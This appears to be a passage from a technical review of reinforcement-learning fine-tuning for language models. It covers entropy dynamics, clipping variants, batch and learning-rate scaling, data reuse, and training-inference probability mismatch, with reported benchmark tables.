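A run can break down even when the sampling and training software agree on every probability. The gradient shows which small change in the weights would raise expected reward, but it no longer applies if the optimiser's step is too large. It is also estimated from a limited number of rollouts, so part of every step is noise. The learning rate and batch size determine how large and how noisy the steps are. Clipping, the KL penalty and any entropy bonus affect whether the policy's answers become more alike or more random, and a run can fail either way.

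### Why entropy usually falls

A model gives each possible next token $v$ a score $z_v$, its logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If the logits change by small amounts $\delta z_v$, each probability changes by

$$\delta\pi(v) = \pi(v)\,(\delta z_v - \overline{\delta z}),$$

where $\overline{\delta z}$ is the average change in logit, weighted by probability. Putting this into the formula for entropy gives

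$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_v \delta\pi(v)\log\pi(v) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(v),\ \delta z_v\big),$$

a result that *CE-GPPO* (2025) also derives. The covariance is positive, and entropy falls, when the tokens whose logits rise most are the ones that were already likely.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80. If the update moves the logits by 0.1 times the gradient, rewarding the most likely token lowers entropy by 0.014, and rewarding either of the others raises it by about 0.03. The policy samples the likely token 70% of the time, so these changes would cancel out on average if rewards were unrelated to probability. In practice entropy tends to fall, because a capable model's likely tokens also tend to appear in correct answers. Penalties have the opposite effect, so penalizing a likely token raises entropy.

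Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that this covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. In runs without any measure to preserve entropy, the score $R$ on test problems followed

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model and dataset. The score rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of $b-a$ when entropy reaches zero. The exchange also becomes less favourable. Going from an entropy of 1.0 to 0.9 gains $0.26a$, but going from 0.1 to 0 gains only $0.11a$.

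The fit covered eleven models from four families and three training algorithms. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. Cui and colleagues report that constants fitted on the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

The formula describes runs in which nobody intervenes to control entropy, and other runs need not follow it. Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its value before training. Accuracy still improved, and ended slightly above that of the comparable run without the bonus. Entropy is also a poor guide to accuracy across methods. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7B model still solved 71.0% of MATH-500. Researchers usually call such a fall entropy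 collapse, but the term does not refer to a lasting loss of performance.

### How entropy explodes

Entropy rises when updates reward unlikely tokens or penalize likely ones. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* tested the effect of removing some tokens' updates in rollouts with positive advantages. Entropy increased uncontrollably without the updates from tokens whose reward lowers entropy, and fell continuously without the updates from the other tokens. An ordinary run therefore depends on a balance between two large effects, and a remedy for low entropy can raise it too far.

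Long answers are especially vulnerable to higher entropy. If each token has a 0.01% chance of ruining the solution, a 1,000-token answer avoids every such error 90% of the time. At 0.1% per token, that falls to 37%. As fewer answers succeed, more groups have identical rewards and provide no reward signal. An entropy bonus still acts on those groups, so it keeps pushing the policy toward randomness while the reward signal opposing it weakens.

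Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30 in the first version and exploded in the next two. Raising the upper clipping limit in the fourth version was not enough to stabilize the entropy. In the fifth, which used a method called Clip-Cov, the entropy still oscillated, but the swings died down.

### Moving the clipping limits

DAPO, the GRPO variant that replaces unanimous groups, also raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. The standard limit mainly restricts unlikely tokens. A rewarded token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching a ratio of 1.2, but one at 0.001 is clipped at 0.0012. If ten batches in a row raise that token to the limit, its probability reaches about 0.006 under the standard limit and 0.012 under DAPO's.

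The lower limit has the opposite effect. It stops penalized tokens from losing probability too quickly and so protects unlikely alternatives. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed both effects by switching off one limit at a time.

Jin and colleagues compared many such changes on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They made four updates per batch and used the same training problems and benchmarks as in their experiments on prompt diversity. The model's entropy before training was 0.37.

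| Change to GRPO | Average accuracy | Pass@64 | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 71.3% | 0.018 |
| Upper limit raised to 0.28 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 0.539 |
| DAPO | 44.0% | 73.2% | 0.479 |
| Lower limit loosened to 0.28 | 43.9% | 67.8% | 0.016 |
| No clipping | 45.0% | 72.0% | 0.067 |
| Clip-Cov | 45.0% | 75.8% | 0.209 |
| KL-Cov | 43.5% | 74.4% | 0.197 |
| Random rewarded tokens dropped | 44.9% | 73.1% | 0.058 |
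| Entropy bonus below 0.37 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 0.309 |
| Rewarded tokens reweighted | 45.7% | 73.2% | 0.187 |
| No negative advantages | 42.3% | 67.7% | 0.015 |
| No positive advantages | 42.7% | 73.5% | 0.884 |

Raising the upper limit increased entropy to above its starting value. Pass@64 improved by 2.5 points, while average accuracy fell by a point. The change is therefore most useful for someone who will sample many answers or continue training. Because it sets no target for entropy, entropy can keep rising.

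More updates per batch amplify the effect of the clipping limits on entropy, whether the limits lower it or raise it. With standard limits, final entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. With the higher upper limit, more updates made entropy rise faster.

Reweighting the loss controls entropy more directly. Jin and colleagues multiplied the loss on rewarded tokens by a weight between 0 and 1. At each step, they raised the weight by 0.05 if entropy was above the target of 0.2 and lowered it by 0.05 if entropy was below. This kept entropy near the target and gave the highest average accuracy in the comparison, but only 0.7 points above plain GRPO.

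### Limiting the tokens that drive entropy

A small share of tokens accounts for much of the covariance between probability and advantage. Clip-Cov, which Cui and colleagues introduced, removes a few of the tokens with the highest covariance from each update. KL-Cov keeps those tokens but applies a KL penalty only to them.

In Cui and colleagues' own tests, the average over seven mathematics benchmarks was as follows.

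| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Higher upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

The gains at 32B are large, but the comparison by Jin and colleagues at 7B found no gain in average accuracy. Clip-Cov mainly raised Pass@64 in that comparison. Dropping random rewarded tokens achieved about 40% of that increase, so choosing tokens by covariance accounts for only part of the benefit.

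Clip-Cov doesn't guarantee stability either. In a 7B run in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the policy still solved 60.8% of MATH-500 at step 3,600, but 400 steps later it solved only 0.2%, and it never recovered. Answers grew until they hit the token limit, and the share with a boxed final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. During the failure, most updates contained no group with differing rewards and no token that Clip-Cov would remove. Although removing tokens can limit a harmful update, it doesn't provide a signal for recovery once nearly every answer fails.

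The February 2026 paper, *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, uses a different measure of each token's influence,

$$S_v = \pi(v)\,\big(H+\log\pi(v)\big).$$

When a token's $S_v$ is above the probability-weighted average over all possible next tokens, rewarding the token lowers entropy and penalizing it raises entropy. One version of the method drops sampled tokens whose $S_v$ is too many standard deviations from the batch average, which takes almost no extra computation. A more exact version first subtracts the average $S_v$ over the vocabulary at that position. The researchers applied both versions mainly to rollouts with negative advantages.

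On 500 held-out problems, the simpler version raised accuracy from 48.0% to 49.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 53.0% to 60.4% for the 14B model. The exact version reached 49.7% and 61.9%, respectively. The method also left fewer problems that the policy always solved or always failed, so more groups would still have differing rewards if training continued. The researchers also report gains on Qwen3-4B, InternLM3-8B and an 8B Llama model.

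### Groups whose rewards are all the same

If the share of unanimous groups grows from 20% to 80%, the number of useful groups falls by three-quarters and the updates become noisier, even though the nominal batch size is unchanged. DAPO's replacement rule keeps the number of useful groups constant. According to Verma, the DAPO paper reports beating DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe on AIME, a mathematics competition, in half the steps, while its plain GRPO baseline scored far lower and collapsed. That result reflects all of DAPO's changes together, so it does not show how much the replacement rule contributed.

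The amount of sampling needed depends on the difficulty of the prompt. With eight rollouts per prompt, the policy must sample about three groups to get a useful one if it solves the prompt 5% of the time, and about 13 if it solves the prompt 1% of the time. Replacement also changes the mix of problems, because prompts of medium difficulty are kept more often.

In the table from Jin and colleagues, DAPO did no better than the higher clipping limit alone. Cheng and colleagues found that simply removing unanimous groups from the loss reduced instability but gave worse performance than their preferred settings, and they left the filter out of their final recipe. The case for dropping these groups is therefore strongest when they make up most of the batch or when a penalty would otherwise act on them.

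### Removing the division by the standard deviation

GRPO divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") omits that division, which makes a moderate difference when answers are scored only as right or wrong. Bay and Yearick showed that, with such rewards, GRPO weights a prompt's update by the standard deviation, so omitting the division weights it by the standard deviation squared. A group with one correct answer out of eight then has 44% of the weight of an evenly split group under Dr. GRPO, compared with 66% under GRPO.

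Graded rewards make the difference much larger. In the example of eight correct answers to an easy counting problem, omitting the division changes the advantage of the answer with a slightly different format from −2.65 to −0.04.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report a failed run with graded rewards in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason about a choice between two gambles and predict what share of people would pick each. They used 13,102 problems, 12 rollouts per problem and a reward of 1 minus the prediction error, plus up to 0.5 for format. Under standard GRPO, the model ended up writing the same expected-value calculation every time and predicting a 50% split, the most common split in the data.

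Changing the reward to use squared error or cross-entropy did not help, and neither did a bonus for diverse predictions. Omitting the division did help, and in that run the mean squared error on test problems fell from 0.069 to 0.015. Zhu, Xie and colleagues attribute the failure to the division giving too much weight to problems whose rewards barely differed, which fits the arithmetic. They do not report repeated runs, so it is unclear how reliably omitting the division prevents the failure.

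A later control run produced the same symptom for a different reason. The run replaced the human choices with random numbers, and the policy again predicted 50% every time and its reasoning became multilingual gibberish, even without the division. With random targets, 50% is the best available guess, so a policy that always gives one answer may have learned all it can from the data.

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each rollout's loss by the rollout's length. That division makes the penalty per token for a 4,000-token wrong answer a quarter of that for a 1,000-token one, so the policy can reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong answers longer. Dividing every rollout's loss by the same constant removes this incentive.

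### KL and entropy terms on easy and hard prompts

Cheng and colleagues tested KL and entropy terms on a set of easy problems and a set of hard ones, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 256 prompts per batch and 16 rollouts per prompt. The model initially solved the easy problems 30% to 60% of the time and the hard ones at most once in 16 attempts.

On the easy set, using both terms gave the highest reward. Without enough regularization, entropy fell early and progress stalled. On the hard set, the same terms destabilized training, and removing both gave the most stable run and a higher reward. Training on mixed sets was also most stable without them.

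When almost every group fails, as on the hard set, the entropy bonus is one of the few terms still changing the policy. Rewarding the rare successes can raise entropy further, because they often contain tokens to which the policy gave low probability. Cheng and colleagues also tried excluding unanimous groups from the KL and entropy terms. Entropy still exploded, though less severely, so the bonus acting on failed groups cannot be the whole explanation.

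A KL penalty can delay or prevent early instability on hard prompts, but stable runs usually don't need one. Cheng and colleagues always paired an entropy bonus with a KL penalty, which limits how far the bonus can push the policy. Without that penalty, the bonus is hard to tune because a small coefficient has no effect and a large one makes entropy rise rapidly. An adaptive bonus avoids part of this problem by switching off once entropy recovers.

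### Learning rate and batch size

A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, so it can support a higher learning rate. If each rollout contributes independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $B$ rollouts has variance $\sigma^2/B$, and an update with learning rate $\eta$ has variance $\eta^2\sigma^2/B$. Keeping that constant requires

$$\eta \propto \sqrt{B}.$$

Cheng and colleagues chose a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ after a search at 1,024 rollouts per update, then compared three ways of setting the rate at 8,192 rollouts. Keeping it at 10⁻⁶ made learning slow. Raising it in proportion to the batch size, to 8 × 10⁻⁶, made training unstable. Raising it with the square root of the batch size, to about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, kept training stable and was faster than the constant rate. They tested only one model at one larger batch size, so the square-root rule is a good first guess for other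 runs but should still be checked with a short trial.

The relevant batch size is the number of rollouts used in each update. If a run samples 8,192 rollouts but splits them into eight equal parts with one update each, the rule should use a batch size of 1,024.

The split of the batch between prompts and rollouts also matters. On the easy problems, changing the number of rollouts per prompt moved held-out reward by 9.2%, while changing the number of prompts moved it by 1.9%. On the hard problems, the figures were 3.1% and 2.2%. Too few prompts made training less stable, and training on hard problems needed more prompts to stay stable. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend using only as many prompts as stable training requires and putting more of the budget into rollouts per prompt.

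### Why more rollouts reduce interference

Cheng and colleagues found that at large budgets, many rollouts with few updates work better than few rollouts with many updates. They attribute this to interference, in which an update for one problem undoes progress on another. In theory, few rollouts with many updates would work better if every problem had its own parameters.

With few rollouts, a prompt the model rarely solves often has no influence on the update. Suppose the success rate on one prompt has dropped to 1%. With 8 rollouts, the group contains a success only 8% of the time, and the rest of the time the other prompts alone determine the update. With 128 rollouts, it contains a success 72% of the time, so the prompt can usually counteract the effect of the others. More rollouts also reduce the noise in each prompt's contribution. Both effects help explain why 128 rollouts per prompt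 spread the improvement more evenly than 8 did.

This benefit has a limit. On the hard set, 512 rollouts per prompt gave a lower final reward than smaller numbers, because so much of the sampling went to problems the model could not solve. On problems the model had failed in all 128 attempts, more rollouts helped it solve a problem at least once in four attempts, but 64 rollouts worked better than 256 for getting all four right. The best number therefore depends on whether the goal is to solve new problems or to solve familiar ones reliably.

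### Reusing the same rollouts

Sampling takes a lot of compute, and training several times on each batch reduces how much sampling is needed. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changes with the number of passes the optimiser makes over each batch before a new one is sampled. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with 128 problems per batch, three rollouts per problem and no KL penalty, and varied only the number of passes. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500. The last column gives results for an alternative to clipping.

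| Model | Before | GRPO, 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes | Alternative, 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 0.2% | 50.6% | 55.8% | 12.0% | 7.4% | 38.0% |
| 3B base | 67.3% | 64.2% | 64.8% | 46.2% | 22.0% | 60.4% |
| 7B base | 55.3% | 73.0% | 72.2% | 71.0% | 0.2% | 20.6% |
| 1.5B Instruct | 52.8% | 58.0% | 54.4% | 37.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 3B Instruct | 64.5% | 65.6% | 61.2% | 45.0% | 8.0% | 55.8% |
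| 7B Instruct | 75.6% | 75.0% | 77.4% | 76.4% | 8.0% | 75.8% |

Four passes were mostly safe, eight damaged the smaller models, and 16 ruined every GRPO run. The 7B models may have withstood eight passes because they trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while the smaller ones trained at 3 × 10⁻⁶. The result is therefore not clear evidence that larger models are more stable.

Clipping fails here because it removes a token's gradient without holding its probability in place. Once a rewarded token passes the limit, its own gradient becomes zero, but updates for other tokens change the same weights and can push its probability further. The alternative, called CFPO, replaces the clipped term with

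$$\rho A - \frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho-1)^2.$$

For a positive advantage, this objective is largest at $\rho = 1+\varepsilon$. With $A=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, its slope at a ratio of 1.5 is −1.5, which pulls the ratio back toward 1.2. The clipped objective has a slope of zero at 1.5.

CFPO kept training stable over more passes through the same data, but at 16 passes the 1.5B base model scored only 2.0% on GSM8K and the 7B base model 5.9%. Çağatan and colleagues also found that CFPO-trained models more often left answers unfinished or switched language, and that reward rose more slowly.

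Splitting a fresh batch into parts and updating on each one is less risky than making repeated passes over the whole batch. In a second set of runs on the 3B model, eight updates on eight different parts of a batch did not cause collapse, while eight passes over the same rollouts made training unstable. Repeated passes push the same tokens in the same direction each time. But the staleness from splitting adds to the staleness from repeating, and splitting the batch could cause collapse in runs that made four passes.

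In experiments by Jin and colleagues, going from one to four updates per batch raised average accuracy by only 0.9 points and lowered Pass@64 by 3.1. Clipping made little difference to accuracy even at four updates, which suggests that its exact form matters mainly when a run reuses data heavily. Offline training on stored programs, which collapsed at every model size, is an extreme case of such reuse.

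### Which choices last in long runs

Most of these comparisons are too short to show whether a setting raises the best score a run can reach or only speeds up early progress. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues designed their 2025 ScaleRL study, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, to separate the two. They described held-out reward after compute $C$ by

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

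Here $R_0$ is the starting reward, $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and the exponent $B$ controls how steeply reward rises.

Recipes differed in their ceilings, but loss averaging, advantage normalization, problem order and the algorithm for handling slightly old rollouts mainly changed how efficiently a run approached its ceiling. The final recipe followed its predicted curve in a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. An early lead is therefore weak evidence that a setting is better, and fitting the curve to a moderately long run is more informative than comparing scores at one early step.

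The result on normalization is consistent with the fix in the human-decisions study. ScaleRL trained mainly on problems with right-or-wrong answers, where changing the divisor alters the relative weight of prompts only moderately. The human-decisions study used graded rewards, which let GRPO turn tiny differences into full-sized advantages. ScaleRL also filters out unanimous groups, while Cheng and colleagues keep them. With no KL or entropy term, keeping them mostly reduces the effective batch size, so this choice is unlikely to determine whether a run is stable.

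### A starting configuration

These settings are a reasonable start for a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model that trains on prompts of mixed difficulty, with a program checking the answers.

| Setting | Starting value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | 128 prompts, 8 rollouts each | Matches the batch at which Cheng and colleagues tuned the learning rate |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶, after a 10-step warm-up | Worked at 1,024 rollouts; scale it with the square root of rollouts per update |
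| Updates per batch | 1 | Avoids stale rollouts, and extra updates add little accuracy |
| Clipping limits | 0.2 below, 0.28 above | Have no effect with one exact update, but protect unlikely tokens if the run later uses more |
| Advantage | Reward minus group mean | Keeps tiny differences in reward from becoming large updates |
| Length averaging | Same divisor for every rollout | Removes the incentive to lengthen wrong answers |
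| KL penalty and entropy bonus | None | The most stable choice on mixed prompts |
| Unanimous groups | Keep | Needs no extra sampling, and no penalty acts on them |

No study tested exactly this combination, so a short trial is necessary. If the budget allows a long run, it is usually best to use extra sampling for more rollouts per prompt and adjust the learning rate to the larger batch. An easy prompt set is a reason to add a small KL penalty and an entropy bonus together. If entropy falls close to zero on mixed prompts and the policy must produce varied answers, Clip-Cov or reweighting is a better next step than a fixed entropy bonus.

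Training mixture-of-experts models may require computing the importance ratio over the whole answer instead of for each token. A decaying learning rate can help when the sampler and trainer assign different probabilities to the same tokens.

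## Making the sampler and the trainer agree on token probabilities

Reinforcement learning systems usually generate rollouts with a fast sampler, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with a separate trainer, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both load the same weights, but they often give the same token different probabilities. Because of this training-inference mismatch, the rollouts come from a slightly different policy than the one the trainer updates, even if the run makes only one update per batch.

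Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the problem in *When Speed Kills Stability*. They were training Qwen3-14B-Base to solve mathematics problems using tools. In all four GRPO runs, the model learned steadily for a while, then the gradient exploded and the model collapsed. The usual fixes did not help. Runs with a single update per batch also failed, so reusing old rollouts could not be the whole explanation, and Liu and colleagues looked for a cause in the software.

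### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In bfloat16, which most developers use for training, numbers just above 256 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258. Predicting a single token takes billions of additions, and the sampler and the trainer do them in different orders.

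The sampler and the trainer add numbers in different orders partly because the sampler produces one token at a time, while the trainer processes a whole answer at once. They also use different kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out operations such as attention. Samplers often store intermediate results in 8 bits to save memory. Zhang, Ding and colleagues list further causes, including splitting a layer across a different number of GPUs, using a different type of GPU, and operations that add numbers in whatever order the GPU's threads finish.

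Even one program can give a token different probabilities at different times. Kernels split long sums into blocks, and the split, which affects rounding, often depends on how many requests they are processing together. The same prompt can therefore get different results depending on how busy the server is. The blogger Willison (2025) quotes a finding by Thinking Machines Lab that this variation in batch size, rather than thread timing, is the main reason language models answer the same request differently. Variation in batch size also adds to the differences between training runs. In mixture-of-experts models, a rounding error can send a token through a different sub-network.

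The errors are tiny for most tokens and large for a few. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* traced one sentence in an answer by Qwen3-8B. After the words "The problem states", the sampler's top choice was "that", while the trainer gave a probability of 56% to a colon and a line break. The two programs' probabilities were nearly the same for most of the other words. In training runs of a 1.7B model, the average error was small, but the log-probability of some tokens differed by almost 1 between the sampler and the trainer.

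Small errors also add up. Suppose the difference in log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.01 for each token, about 1% of the token's probability, and the errors are independent. Their variances add, so over an answer of 10,000 tokens the standard deviation is

$$0.01\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=1.$$

The two programs then typically disagree about the probability of the whole answer by a factor of about $e^1 \approx 2.7$ in either direction. Errors in the same direction add up faster. An average error of 0.001 per token would add up to 10 over the same answer, a factor of $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$.

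### Training with an exact sampler

VeXact is a sampler built to measure how much damage mismatch does. Its probabilities match those of the FSDP trainer to the last bit, because it uses the trainer's own implementation of the model and kernels that always add numbers in the same order. It was compared with vLLM in otherwise identical runs. The runs used REINFORCE, a simple method that makes one update per batch and does not clip, because clipping could have hidden the effect of mismatch.

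The largest comparison used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, and answers of up to 20,480 tokens. With vLLM, the run improved until step 280 and then got worse. Training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and validation reward on the 2024 AIME competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training reward reached 0.753 and validation reward 0.534.

The 30B comparison is the best evidence that mismatch can break a run by itself, because its two runs differed only in the sampler. With only one run per sampler, the size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction is better established, because in GRPO runs on a 1.7B model, training with VeXact stayed stable under three seeds and was also more stable than training with vLLM on a second prompt set.

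### Two sources of old probabilities

GRPO's importance ratio requires the probability of each token under the policy that sampled it. The trainer can recompute that probability or use the one the sampler recorded when it chose the token. The VeXact paper tests both options with vLLM on the 1.7B model, making four updates per batch.

| Sampler and old probabilities | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact | Stayed around 0.93 |
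| vLLM, recomputed by the trainer | Fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then fell to almost zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM, recorded by the sampler | Fell to about 0.4 but not to zero |

Recomputing fails because the recomputed ratio leaves out the mismatch. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the trainer gives it 0.25. At the first update, the recomputed ratio is 0.25/0.25 = 1, so the token gets full weight. But its weight should be 0.5, because it appears in the rollouts twice as often as it would if the trainer had generated them. In the experiment, these errors biased the updates because they shifted the loss more for tokens with negative advantages than for tokens with positive ones.

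The same flaw explains why KL estimates did not show the early damage. When the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, the estimates compare the trainer's current policy with its own old policy, so they leave out any differences between the trainer and the sampler. Two common estimates stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward fell by more than half. When calculated with the sampler's recorded probabilities, both estimates rose noticeably.

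Using the recorded probability gives the token in the example its correct weight of 0.5, but mismatch between the sampler and the trainer can then cause clipping even before the policy has changed. If the token came from a bad rollout, it gets no gradient because its ratio is already below the lower limit of 0.8. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that this approach clipped far more tokens than the alternatives and did not produce lasting improvement in a 4B model.

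The gradient also still comes from the trainer's calculation, so an update that raises a token's probability in the trainer may not raise it in the sampler. In the first ten steps of a run on GSM8K, the VeXact researchers found that 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction from what their advantage called for, compared with none when using VeXact. The test covered only the start of training, so it doesn't establish that these changes caused the later decline.

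### Correcting and rejecting mismatched rollouts

The most direct remedy is to recompute the old probabilities and multiply each token's loss by the missing factor,

$$c_t=\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(o_t)}{\pi^{\text{sampler}}_{\text{old}}(o_t)},$$

which is 0.5 in the example. This is importance sampling. Multiplying the factors for a whole answer together gives a correction with no bias, but its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the answer, as Li and Liu (2025) showed. In the 10,000-token example, the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 1. If it is normally distributed, a corrected batch is worth about $e^{-1}$, or 37%, as many rollouts as the same batch without mismatch. At 40,000 tokens the standard deviation is 2, and the share falls to $e^{-4}$, or about 2%.

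Truncated importance sampling avoids this by correcting each token separately and capping the factor:

$$\sum_t \min(c_t,\ \tau_{\text{tok}})\,\ell_t.$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the token's ordinary clipped loss, and the cap $\tau_{\text{tok}}$ is usually 2. The cap stops a rare token from dominating the update, but it leaves part of the largest mismatches uncorrected.

Rejection instead drops the whole rollout if its total mismatch is too large:

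$$\mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_t K(c_t)\le \tau_{\text{seq}}\Big]\sum_t \ell_t,\qquad K(c)=c-1-\log c.$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $K$ is the estimator from GRPO's KL penalty, applied here to the sampler and the trainer, so it is zero when their probabilities agree. In this version, $\ell_t$ uses the probabilities the sampler recorded.

The VeXact paper sets $\tau_{\text{seq}}$ to 0.001. If that limit applied to the total over an answer, it would reject nearly every long answer. In the 10,000-token example, $K$ averages about 0.00005 per token, which adds up to 0.5. The limit probably applies to the average per token, as it does in the trust-region masking work it was taken from.

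On the 1.7B model, truncation combined with rejection tracked the exact run most closely. Rejection alone tracked it less closely, and even less so when the score used the ratio between the current policy and the sampler, which mixes the mismatch with ordinary learning. The comparison didn't include truncation alone. Even the best combination discards some useful rollouts, and choosing the limits is largely guesswork without an exact run to compare against.

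Liu and colleagues proposed the geometric mean of the factors $c_t$ as a score that is less sensitive to length. In the 10,000-token example, its logarithm has a standard deviation of only 0.0001, so an answer does not fail merely because it is long. But errors in opposite directions cancel, and one badly mismatched token can go unnoticed. DeepSeek adopted the method for its V3.2 model, and the training library verl added it as an option. Liu and colleagues have since corrected several derivations in their article and limited its claims to the runs that support them.

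### Float16 instead of bfloat16

Changing the number format may remove most of the mismatch without any correction. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, compared bfloat16 with float16, an older format that also uses 16 bits. Bfloat16 has 8 bits for the exponent, which sets the range of possible numbers, and 7 for the fraction, which sets the precision. Float16 has 5 bits for the exponent and 10 for the fraction. The next number after 1 is 1.0078 in bfloat16 and 1.00098 in float16, so rounding errors are about eight times smaller in float16.

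The drawback of float16 is its narrower range. It cannot store numbers above about 66,000, and it rounds very small gradients to zero. Loss scaling addresses the second problem by multiplying the loss by a large number before computing the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same number before updating the weights. Pretraining benefits from bfloat16's wide range, but the model's weights have settled into a known range by the time reinforcement learning begins. Values in very large models could still exceed float16's range.

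When Qi and colleagues scored the same model's answers with both programs, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller in float16. To test whether this made training more stable, they built a small prompt set that any sound algorithm should be able to master. They sampled 40 answers to each problem in the MATH dataset from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and kept the 1,460 problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time.

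The model could already solve every problem in this set some of the time, so training accuracy should approach 100%. Qi and colleagues suggest 95% as the passing threshold. If a run falls short, the algorithm or the software is probably at fault, whereas low accuracy on an ordinary prompt set could just mean that the problems were too hard. The test doesn't measure performance on unseen problems. The table gives results for the two training libraries they used, verl and Oat.

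| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | bfloat16 | 73% in verl, 84% in Oat | Collapsed |
| GRPO with truncated importance sampling | bfloat16 | 82% in verl, 88% in Oat | Collapsed |
| GRPO with a whole-answer correction and rejection | bfloat16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Simple policy gradient with importance sampling | float16 | 99% | Stable |

On AIME 2024, the stable bfloat16 run scored 34% and the float16 run 39%. In float16, the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. With other models, a LoRA run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after about 600 steps in bfloat16, and a full fine-tuning run on a 3B Llama-based model became unstable after about 150. Both stayed stable in float16. Keeping the trainer in bfloat16 and running the sampler in 32-bit precision also prevented collapse, but made sampling nearly three times slower.

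The small prompt set alone doesn't explain why the bfloat16 runs collapsed, since the float16 run used the same prompts and reached 99%. With 64 problems per batch, the policy went through all 1,460 every 23 batches, so someone who saw only the bfloat16 runs could easily blame repetition.

### Making the programs match exactly

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order however many requests are processed together. They are slower because they can't always split a batch in the fastest way. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, compared with 61.5% for the original kernels from Thinking Machines Lab.

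These kernels make a sampler repeatable, but its token probabilities can still differ from the trainer's unless both programs do the same arithmetic. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates exact agreement for a 1.7B model, with vLLM as the sampler and TorchTitan as the trainer. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, also by Zhang, Ding and colleagues, fixes the order of addition across GPUs as well as within them, so vLLM and FSDP gave identical probabilities even when they split the model across different numbers of GPUs. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) brought exact agreement to Megatron by using a shared specification of every detail that affects rounding.

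Runs with exact agreement have also become faster. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) reports that optimizing a training system with matching numerics cut generation time from 262 to 5.4 seconds and training time from 157 to 17.1 seconds. The baseline was an unoptimized version of the same system, so these figures don't show how much exact agreement slows a run.

Running the sampler and the trainer at the same low precision is a partial alternative. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) found that using the 8-bit format FP8 only in the sampler caused a larger mismatch in larger mixture-of-experts models. Using FP8 for training too removed the part of the mismatch that came from the difference in format. The mismatch does not always grow with model size. In the dense models that Liang and colleagues trained with an FP8 sampler, it was larger at 1.7B than at 4B. They used different training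 problems for the two sizes, which may account for some of that difference.

In long agent tasks, some rollouts take minutes and others take hours, so developers often let the trainer continue while the sampler finishes with older weights. For these stale rollouts, the sampler and trainer compute different token probabilities because their weights differ, and no kernel can fix that.

### Numerical fault or training problem

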